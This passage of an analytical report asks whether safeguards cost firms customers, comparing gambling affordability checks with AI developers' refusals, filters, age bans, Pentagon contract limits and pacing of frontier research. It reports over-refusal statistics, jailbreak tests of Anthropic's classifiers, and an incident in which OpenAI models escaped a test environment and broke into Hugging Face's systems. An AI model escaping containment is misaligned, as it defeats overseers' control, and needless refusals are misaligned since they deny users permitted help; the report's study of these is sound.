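|---|---|---|
| First, largest operators only | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours |
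| Final | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

Fewer than 0.5% of customers exceed the £5,000 threshold. *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in November the Commission named the groups that will work on the details, and that it plans to confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year.

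During the early stages, the Commission won't take enforcement action against an operator that does nothing after an assessment flags a customer, provided it meets its other duties. This should discourage operators from closing accounts or demanding bank statements at the first sign of debt. But until the Commission enforces the response to an assessment as well as the assessment itself, an operator that limits a customer's deposits could lose that customer to a large rival that saw the same warning and ignored it, or to a smaller one that didn't have to do the assessment.

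## Do AI developers lose customers when they add safeguards?

People can often switch from one AI assistant to another in seconds. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 388 users in late 2025, found that many people used several assistants and treated them as interchangeable. A developer could therefore easily lose business over a safeguard, but the loss might be hard to see. If ChatGPT refuses a request, the user can ask Grok instead and return to ChatGPT later, so OpenAI loses that question without losing the account.

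The friction takes five main forms.

| Safeguard | What the customer notices | Who probably notices most |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The model declines to answer | People who ask about sensitive subjects, even in jokes or fiction |
| Separate filter on requests and answers | A blocked request or a slower reply | Chemists, biologists and security researchers |
| Age check | A face scan or a request for an identity document | Teenagers, and adults whom the system takes for teenagers |
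| Vetted access to a sensitive ability | An application and a wait | Organisations that do sensitive work |
| Limit in a contract | Uses that the customer has to give up | Governments and large companies |

Some AI safeguards have close equivalents in gambling. Once an adult has passed an age check for a casino or a chatbot, it usually doesn't affect them again. A limit in an AI developer's contract is more like the annual loss limit at Paf, the Åland government's gambling company, because in both cases the seller permanently gives up some business.

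Vetted access lets customers apply once instead of facing obstacles at every sensitive request. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two Anthropic products built on the same model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A security company that would have left over blocked requests may therefore stay with Anthropic if its application succeeds.

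### Blocked requests and computing costs

Anthropic has published detailed figures for the filters on its Claude models. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), uses separate AI models to screen users' prompts and Claude's responses. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into answering forbidden requests. The filter cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a new chip for running AI models. Anthropic reported on two other designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

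| Anthropic's filter | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Added computing |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2025 | 0.38% | 23.7% |
| Full check on every exchange, 2026 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage check for everyday use, 2026 | 0.05% | 3.5% |

The two-stage design runs a light check on every exchange and a stronger one only on those that look suspicious. It refuses 12 more queries per 100,000 than the full check but needs far less computing power. Developers can reduce friction for users further, but doing so is expensive.

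Refusals affect some users more than others. At the average refusal rate, someone who asked Claude ten questions a day would have run into the first filter about 14 times a year and the two-stage one about twice. Few customers would leave over that. But the first filter wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a standard test of general knowledge and 26% of those in a much harder, graduate-level test, so a chemist who asked 20 of the harder questions would have had about five blocked. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes, so newer versions may do better.

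Biologists can have a similar problem when the model itself refuses. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs, reports how three Claude models responded to toxin sequences and harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins but also 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and only 7% of the harmless sequences. With a more accurate model, a developer can avoid most mistaken refusals and give up little protection.

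The third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused almost nothing. A biologist frustrated with Sonnet could switch to Haiku, much as the gambler Coral blocked moved to Ladbrokes, which had the same owner. Anthropic would keep the customer, but the safeguard would have failed if the customer was dangerous.

OpenAI has tried to make some of its checks unnoticeable to users. It sometimes runs its most careful one, the Safety Reasoner, alongside the conversation so that the user doesn't have to wait, but a harmful answer may then reach the user before the check finishes. OpenAI also monitors its Astra model for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools. *Exstill* cites the company's statement that this takes significant computing power, but gives no figure. Customers never see this cost directly, though it may lead to higher prices or tighter usage limits.

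### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed AI models, and vote for the better one or a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used these votes to measure how much people dislike refusals.

Pasch started with 57,477 comparisons and kept the 49,938 in which the user had sent only one prompt, so that each vote reflected a single pair of answers. He then labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. In an ethical refusal, the model cites safety, law or morality, while in a technical refusal it cites something it can't do, such as look up today's gold price. In a disclaimer, the model raises one of these concerns but still attempts the task. The classifier matched the hand labels for 88% of the answers that weren't used to train it.

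| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

People preferred an ethical refusal to an ordinary answer only 4% of the time. Some of the difference could have come from weaker models refusing more often, so Pasch also controlled for which models were being compared and for the length and relevance of their answers. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of being preferred by 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical refusal, so people seem to mind a refusal more when it is made on ethical grounds than when the model is unable to help.

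Many of these refusals were probably unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful content, did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to an ethical refusal. The unflagged prompts included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of votes when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not, so users partly accept a justified refusal. Even for flagged prompts, though, the other answer won about four times as often as the refusal.

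The wording of a refusal also affects how users react. Longer refusals won more votes, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a separate user study, found that people reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial answers. How the model responded also explained about 22% of the variation in whether people considered the response ethically appropriate, while the user's intent explained almost none. Better writing might therefore reduce the penalty for refusing without making the model less strict.

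A model that loses a Chatbot Arena vote because it refused a request wouldn't necessarily lose a customer. Chatbot Arena shows users another model's response alongside the refusal, whereas a ChatGPT customer sees only the refusal and may assume that every assistant would refuse. Voting also takes little effort, while leaving an assistant can mean losing saved conversations and learning a new product. And because the site hides the models' names until after the vote, the result can't reflect any trust that a company has earned by being careful.

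A vote also concerns one prompt, whereas a customer judges an assistant on hundreds. Ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of the answers. Suppose a model wins 36% of its votes when it answers and 8% when it refuses. At that refusal rate, it wins about 35.2% overall, less than one point below a model that never refuses. The loss is small for a general assistant, but it could be large for a company whose customers mostly ask risky questions.

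Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same website to estimate market shares. They found that commercial models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often, which let the weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. If all models followed the same refusal policy, the commercial ones could gain share. The study therefore shows a first-mover penalty and its removal by a common rule, but only in a simulation. Its market shares are based on people choosing between free answers, and the common rule would have to apply to open-source models as well.

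### What users do after a refusal

A developer could measure the effect of refusals properly by refusing some users at random, but it would then have to answer dangerous requests from the others. Chatbot output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation instead, comparing what users did after refusals and after answers to near-identical prompts in two public collections of conversations with 15 models.

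In seven of Kireyev's 13 precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. Among general users of GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points, so if 50 out of 100 users would have continued after an answer, about 42 would have continued after a refusal.

For some models, simply comparing users who were refused with those who weren't would have greatly exaggerated the effect of refusals. Users of one model, Koala, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but when Kireyev compared similar prompts, the gap shrank to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whether or not the model refuses. A developer that looked only at its raw figures could therefore blame its safeguards for departures that would have happened anyway.

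Users who stay are not necessarily satisfied. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 78% of the messages that users wrote after a refusal repeated the forbidden request or pushed it further. These users count as retained, though the developer may not want to keep them.

At the 0.05% refusal rate in Anthropic's figures, a filter would refuse 50 of every 100,000 queries. Even at the top of Kireyev's range, those refusals would end about nine conversations early. The estimate is rough because the research sites attracted enthusiasts and testers, and most of the models are now old.

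Kireyev didn't measure cancelled subscriptions or closed accounts, and wrote that nobody had measured the effect of refusals on users for any commercial model. Shorter conversations may not cost the developer money if subscribers keep paying, because someone on a flat monthly fee is cheaper to serve when they send fewer messages.

### Character.AI and its ban on under-18s

Character.AI, which lets people chat with AI versions of fictional characters, provides a more direct test because it withdrew its main product from all users under 18. According to The Decoder, it had 20 million monthly users before the ban, who spent an average of 80 minutes a day on it. Most were in Generation Z or younger, but that generation includes people in their twenties, so this doesn't establish how many were under 18.

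Character.AI announced the ban on 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits had accused it of endangering children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). From 25 November, users under 18 could no longer have open-ended chats with its characters. Until then, the company limited them to two hours a day. It also planned to check ages with biometric scans or government identity documents, according to Sacra. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, expected that "some users will churn" (quoted in Coinlive, *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures*).

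The published figures don't show how many users Character.AI lost after the ban. Coinlive reported more than 28 million monthly users, well above The Decoder's figure. After the ban, Synaptic's *Market overviews* gave a figure of 195 million for Character.AI in early 2026, but this probably counts visits rather than people, so it can't be compared with either earlier figure. By Synaptic's measure, Character.AI still appeared to be about twice the size of its closest competitor in role-play, JanitorAI, which had 97 million.

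The ban may also have removed fewer teenagers than intended. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people who use Character.AI, describes the platform's age restrictions as weakly enforced and easy to avoid with a false age. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the number of under-18 users had already fallen noticeably after earlier safeguards, including limits on romantic conversations and a tool for parents.

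Some users moved to competitors with weaker safeguards, which is a first-mover penalty in the strict sense. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found dozens of small companion sites, many of which checked age with nothing more than a tick box. British gambling sites used the same kind of check before 2007. Developers advertised to Character.AI's users on Reddit. One of them, Dennis Colley, said of people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." Another developer, Rudolf Fancsiki, thought stronger age checks would only drive users away.

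The sites in the investigation were small, however. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month. OpenCharacter reached 100,000 users, and its founder said the first ones came from Character.AI's online communities. Even if all 100,000 came from Character.AI, they would be only 0.5% of its 20 million users, and some may have arrived before the ban. Other teenagers went to larger uncensored services, but the Bureau doesn't say how many.

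### Did the ban bankrupt Character.AI?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The timing alone does not show that trying to protect children caused the bankruptcy.

The company's accounts don't support that conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's statement to the court.

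| Character.AI | Average or peak per month |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | $13.8m |
| Computing costs, 2025 | $10m |
| Computing costs, January–August 2026 | About $7m |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | About $2.5m |
| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3m |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8m–9m |

Before the ban in 2025, the company had 20 million users and spent about 50 cents a month per user on computing alone. Even in its best month, it earned only about 27 cents per user. The company therefore lost money on the average user, and losing a teenager who paid nothing may have reduced its losses.

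Even if the ban had wiped out all $5.3m of the company's revenue, that would be less than the company's loss for August 2026. A return to its best month's revenue would still not have covered computing and salaries.

Character.ai told the court that legal costs had contributed to its bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). These costs came from alleged harm to users, so they are better evidence of the cost of weak safeguards than of strong ones. The ban may also have saved money by preventing further lawsuits, but those savings wouldn't appear in the accounts.

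Users also had other reasons to leave. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes their anger about adverts, usage limits and a smaller choice of models as well as guardrails. The company introduced adverts in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. An adult who left in February 2026 may have been tired of the adverts and unaffected by the ban.

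The Character.AI case shows that young users look for a substitute when one company bans them, and that competitors will try to recruit them. The company's financial problems began long before the ban, so to measure the ban's effect it would have to compare monthly users and revenue by age group before and after 25 November 2025.

The effect of OpenAI's age checks is even harder to assess from outside. In January 2026 the company began to introduce a system that estimates from users' behaviour whether they are under 18. Between August 2025 and February 2026, ChatGPT's share of daily users among the top seven chatbot apps in the United States fell from 57% to 42%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). But ChatGPT's number of daily users had been falling since before January, and Google's Gemini, which comes with Android phones, doubled its share over the same period. The age checks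 could have had an effect, but these figures provide no evidence of one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). This label means the government considers a supplier a possible danger to its own systems. It threatens more than the disputed contract, because other companies that work for the Pentagon may have to stop using the product in that work.

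In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200m each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic therefore stood to lose up to $200m from its contract, as well as future defence work, and the other three were well placed to take over the work.

This would be a first-mover penalty if one of those competitors took the work without the two limits, because Anthropic would then have lost business to a less strict company. If the Pentagon instead agreed to similar limits with another company, the dispute also involved something besides the safeguard, such as who had the right to enforce it.

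The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

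That argument could affect other safeguards too. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can update its filters and stop misuse, but a military customer may object that the developer could use the same control to switch off a weapon. Better engineering might not remove that objection, because it concerns the developer's control rather than delay or inconvenience.

A common rule would also be hard to obtain here. British bookmakers could support a rule that the government imposed on all of them, because the government wasn't their customer. A US government that refuses these limits in its own contracts has little reason to require every AI developer to insist on them.

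### Did Anthropic gain consumers instead?

The dispute coincided with a surge in Claude's popularity. Apptopia estimates that Claude's share of daily chatbot app users in the United States rose from about 1.5% in January 2026 to nearly 4% in February. On 28 February, as news of the dispute spread, Claude became the most popular app in Apple's US store for the first time.

Claude had already been climbing since late January. Apptopia attributed the rise mainly to product improvements and advertising campaigns for the app, rather than sympathy for Anthropic. That is an informed guess, since Apptopia didn't report asking users for their reasons, and some people may well have downloaded Claude because Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon.

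The later figures suggest more than a brief protest. Claude's share reached 16.6% in July and fell to 14.4% in August, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Downloads peaked in March, at about 7.4m if August's 3.2m was 57% below the peak, but daily users kept rising until June. People who installed the app only in protest would probably have stopped using it by then.

Anthropic lost the Pentagon's trust and gained many consumers within a few months, but the evidence doesn't show that the dispute with the Pentagon caused the gain. Surveying new users in March 2026, or comparing people who had heard of the dispute with people who hadn't, could have helped show whether it did.

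A developer with strict safeguards can still win consumers quickly. Anthropic was already running filters on Claude when the app's share rose more than tenfold. But Claude might have grown faster without them, so its growth doesn't show whether safeguards lose customers. The same is true of Paf's record revenue. Apptopia's figures end in August, so they don't cover customers' reaction to the safeguards on Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

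### Companies that buy AI models

Business customers could matter more than consumers, because one company may send millions of requests, but the evidence about them is the weakest. Kireyev points out that a company that builds an app on someone else's model usually can't adjust how often the model refuses. It can only switch suppliers, which also changes the quality, speed and price it gets. So when a company leaves a strict developer, an outsider can't easily tell whether it left because of the safeguards.

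The effect of safeguards should also depend on the customer. A role-play app sells the kind of conversation that safeguards interrupt, so it may lose a user each time the model refuses. A bank that uses a chatbot for customer service has more to fear from an offensive or dangerous answer than from an unnecessary refusal, and may prefer the stricter model. A drug company might want strict filters for most staff and vetted access with fewer restrictions for its chemists. A company that dislikes every developer's filter can run an open-weight model itself.

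Developers have sometimes added safeguards for all their customers without waiting for a rule. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025, after they were unable to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. Most such measures were still voluntary. The companies evidently considered the commercial cost bearable, at least compared with the risk of a disaster or of stricter laws. The cost to each would also have been lower because several acted in the same year.

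The best evidence would come from the developers' own records. Developers can see which business accounts ran into a new filter and whether those accounts spent less in the following months than similar ones that didn't. Kireyev's method could also be useful, because it needs only existing conversation logs and costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations.

### The cost of weak safeguards

A developer can also lose customers by having too few safeguards. Early in 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a public scandal by producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. If consumers quickly left products with weak safeguards, Grok should have started losing users.

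Grok's lax safeguards did not drive customers away, at least at first. According to Apptopia, its share of daily users in the United States rose from 12% in August 2025 to over 15% in February 2026, and its worldwide share rose from 4% to 6%. The average time users spent in the app each day rose from under 14 minutes to nearly 22. The lax safeguards may have attracted some people, but Grok also benefits from its connection to the social network X.

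Grok did less well afterwards. Its US downloads didn't rise again until August, and its daily users didn't increase in any month from March to July. A wider decline explains part of this, since daily use of chatbot apps fell after May, but Grok had stopped growing about three months earlier. The scandal could have had a delayed effect, or users could have moved to Claude, which was growing fast. Downloads rose by 16.6% in a month when xAI released a new model in August, so the product seems to have mattered a good deal.

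Weak safeguards may become expensive because of people other than consumers. Most Grok users weren't in the images, and most adults on Character.AI had no child at risk. Families sued Character.AI, and lawyers and regulators followed. A company facing that prospect has a reason to add safeguards even if every customer dislikes them, but the lawsuits and regulatory action may come years after the safeguards would have driven customers away.

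## Is the larger cost to AI developers lost customers or lost time?

A gambling company that adds an age check risks losing sales. An AI developer that delays a new model to test it may lose few sales at first, because customers can keep using the old one. But its competitors keep working during the delay, so it may fall behind them and then lose customers when one of them releases a better model.

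A developer's position matters more if each model helps to build the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its own successors. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

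Suppose developers A and B start with equally capable models, and each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before: 12 weeks, then six, then three. B stops all its research for the first six weeks, while A continues.

| Week | A's capability | B's capability | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 times |

B stays six weeks behind, but A's lead in capability keeps growing because six weeks of work produces more as progress speeds up. B would fall further behind in time only if A's lead also drew resources away from B, such as researchers who prefer to work for the leader or customers whose payments fund its computing power. B would catch up if it could copy A's methods.

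Developers also have to divide their chips between research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an example developer that uses 64% of its computing power for research on new capabilities and 19% to serve customers. In the version where it slows its research, research gets 19% and customers get 51%. A developer that slows its research could therefore sell more for a while, until rivals' models are clearly better. The example developer also spends 4% of its computing power on safety filters, so even a safeguard that customers never notice can take computing power away from research.

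### Rivals in developers' safety policies

The safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all refer to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

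Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on what others do. Anthropic used to promise to hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought every developer should do.

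The reasoning in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses is mainly that a safeguard does little good if other developers lack it, rather than that it loses customers. If one developer refuses to help with a weapon and another doesn't, a dangerous user can go to the second, and the first has inconvenienced its honest customers for little benefit. A gambling operator that adds safeguards alone has the same problem when a customer it has blocked opens an account elsewhere.

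The drawback is that the least careful developer can lower everyone's standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could in principle drop to 41% if it judged that overall risk would hardly change. Its promise to stay stricter than the rival prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, but helps little if the rival has almost no safeguards. However, a company may be more likely to keep a conditional promise than an absolute one it can't sustain.

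The companies also judge for themselves whether they have met their own conditions. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at its highest risk level, "critical", until it can build better controls. In July 2026 its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Several outside experts thought this might have crossed the threshold (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI didn't confirm whether it had.

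### Calls for a common pace

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,386.

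Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of problem that Schelling described among hockey players. The signatories know the industry well, so their account of the pressure deserves some weight. But they made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, according to a count reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Signing did not commit their employers to anything, and the statement does not specify whether companies fear losing customers, investors or their lead in research.

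In September, Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation to slow the whole industry and said that Anthropic had already slowed down on its own. The company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, or how reliably the model does what its developers intend.

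Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei called this an experiment and suggested 60 to 90 days as the starting point for a legal requirement. The difference is consistent with a company that would accept a long wait only if its rivals had to wait too.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed common limits, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and Larsen and colleagues added that a company could game the measure.

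### How much time did Anthropic give up?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

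The group got this figure by adding the delay to its computer model of AI progress. It assumed that only the pretraining run stops. Researchers continue to use existing models to run experiments and improve their methods, so the run that starts in January should benefit from six more weeks of research. If Anthropic had stopped that research too, the resulting delay would presumably have been much closer to six weeks. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

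Waiting periods delay developers more, because they have to wait again with each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long these waits would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Research would continue during each wait, using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

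| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
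| Capability research limited to 15% of computing power | About a year | Rapid self-improvement of AI | Larsen and Dean |

All these estimates come from the same group or its model, so they don't confirm one another. The waiting-period figures also assume that developers follow the rule throughout a period of very rapid progress. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought 14 days far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared the commitment to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

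Amodei and the forecasters may both be right about the six weeks, because customers could get the next Claude model six weeks late while Anthropic's research falls behind by only a few days. In that case, Anthropic would have lost more in sales than in its competitive position. But the forecasters estimated when dangerous capabilities would arrive, not how Anthropic would then rank against OpenAI or Google.

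Anthropic may also have lost more than the weeks of delayed pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Unlike delaying a training run, this reduces the amount of capabilities research.

### What formal models predict

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that careful development takes extra time and money, and that a company loses most by it when being first is valuable. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They thought the race between AI companies might never end, with each always trying to stay ahead. A company far ahead in such a race would have less reason to trade safety for speed.

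"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate: they trust each other, gain a lot if they all cooperate, lose a lot if none do, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by cheating on the others. In the two-firm gambling example, a firm loses £100 by checking alone and gains £130 by dropping its check while the other keeps it. For an AI developer, both amounts would be larger if a small lead grew into a big one.

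Askell and colleagues assumed that being first would bring at least a moderate advantage so that they could study a pessimistic case. They didn't predict that it would.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms either too hasty or too slow. In their model, two firms choose whether to release a product now or test it first. The product may be unsafe, and a firm that releases early gets a larger share of the later market.

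An invented example shows how the rush happens. Two firms use such similar technology that their products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 10% chance that they are unsafe. If the products are safe, the market is worth £10m in the first year and £40m in the second. If they are unsafe, each firm that has released one pays £100m. A year of testing reveals whether they are safe. Firms that release in the same year split the market equally, but a firm that releases a year before the other keeps 80% of the second year's sales.

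| Situation | Firm A expects | Firm B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both test for a year | £18m | £18m |
| Only A releases early | £27.8m | £7.2m |
| Both release early | £12.5m | £12.5m |

Each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early and expect £12.5m instead of £18m.

Now suppose that late entrants lose no market share and that testing reveals nothing. If A releases early, B can watch what happens. B expects £18m if it waits and £12.5m if it releases alongside A, so each firm would rather the other released first. Choi and colleagues found cases in which two firms would earn the most in total if both released early, but only one or neither does.

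In their full model, firms rush at moderate risk and wait too much at higher risk. At very high risk, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. A rush is also more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, because a firm with a safe product is then more likely to face a rival that has one too. Similar technology is common in AI, since developers use similar methods.

In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. A developer can do that with a chatbot on its own servers, but not with an open-weight system that people have already downloaded. The model also covers when to release a product, not how fast to do research, so it fits lost sales better than a delay in training.

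*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the research race and leaves customers' payments out of each developer's objective. Three developers each choose how much computing power to devote to capability research during the period when AI takes over that research. They compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of a catastrophe. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximised their joint interests, the figures would be 69 months and 4.1%.

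One developer's restraint achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down. Developers must also cut research drastically to gain much time, because they keep installing more chips. Halving research's share of computing power from 50% to 25% extends the period only from 18 months to 22.1 months. By Gan's formula, extending it to 69 months would require cutting that share to less than 0.1%. The common rule is therefore close to a ban on capability research, and much stricter than anything Amodei has proposed.

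Gan inferred how much developers want the prize rather than measuring it. He assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then calculated how much they would have to want the prize to do so. If they go fast for another reason, such as believing the chance of catastrophe is much lower than 75%, he would be wrongly attributing their speed to competition. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and isn't an estimate based on data. When Gan used 25% instead, competition explained less of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule.

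### Is the race overstated?

Askell and colleagues cited research suggesting that the advantages of entering a market late often outweigh those of being first. Anthropic was founded after OpenAI and Google DeepMind, yet by September 2026 it was winning the AI race, according to the political communication scholar Dave Karpf in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

A follower can often copy the leader, which makes lost time easier to recover. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argued that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. In Gan's model, developers that immediately published all their findings would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. Real companies keep their best methods secret for as long as they can, so a lead still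 has some value.

A lead in computing power may also matter more than a lead of a few months. Parrack argued in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. By the same reasoning, a developer with far more chips than its rivals could make up for a pause, but a small one might not.

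Developers have also survived interruptions. Nolan reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks in the summer of 2026 because of US export controls. Claude's share of American chatbot app users was still far higher that July than in January. But the interruption affected sales, while Anthropic could presumably continue its research. OpenAI is a closer comparison because it paused its own model training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. So a developer can stop training without waiting for its rivals, at least after a serious incident and for a limited time.

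Anthropic caught up with older companies mostly before AI was doing much of the research, so its experience may be a poor guide to the future. If progress keeps accelerating, a developer that pauses for six weeks in 2027 will give up more capability gains than it would have in 2024.

Amodei wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that other companies became much more interested in the practice once candidates gave this as their reason. If he is right, a company that acts first can gain researchers even if it loses customers or time. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sets this example while racing to build superintelligence, and that this encourages others to race too.

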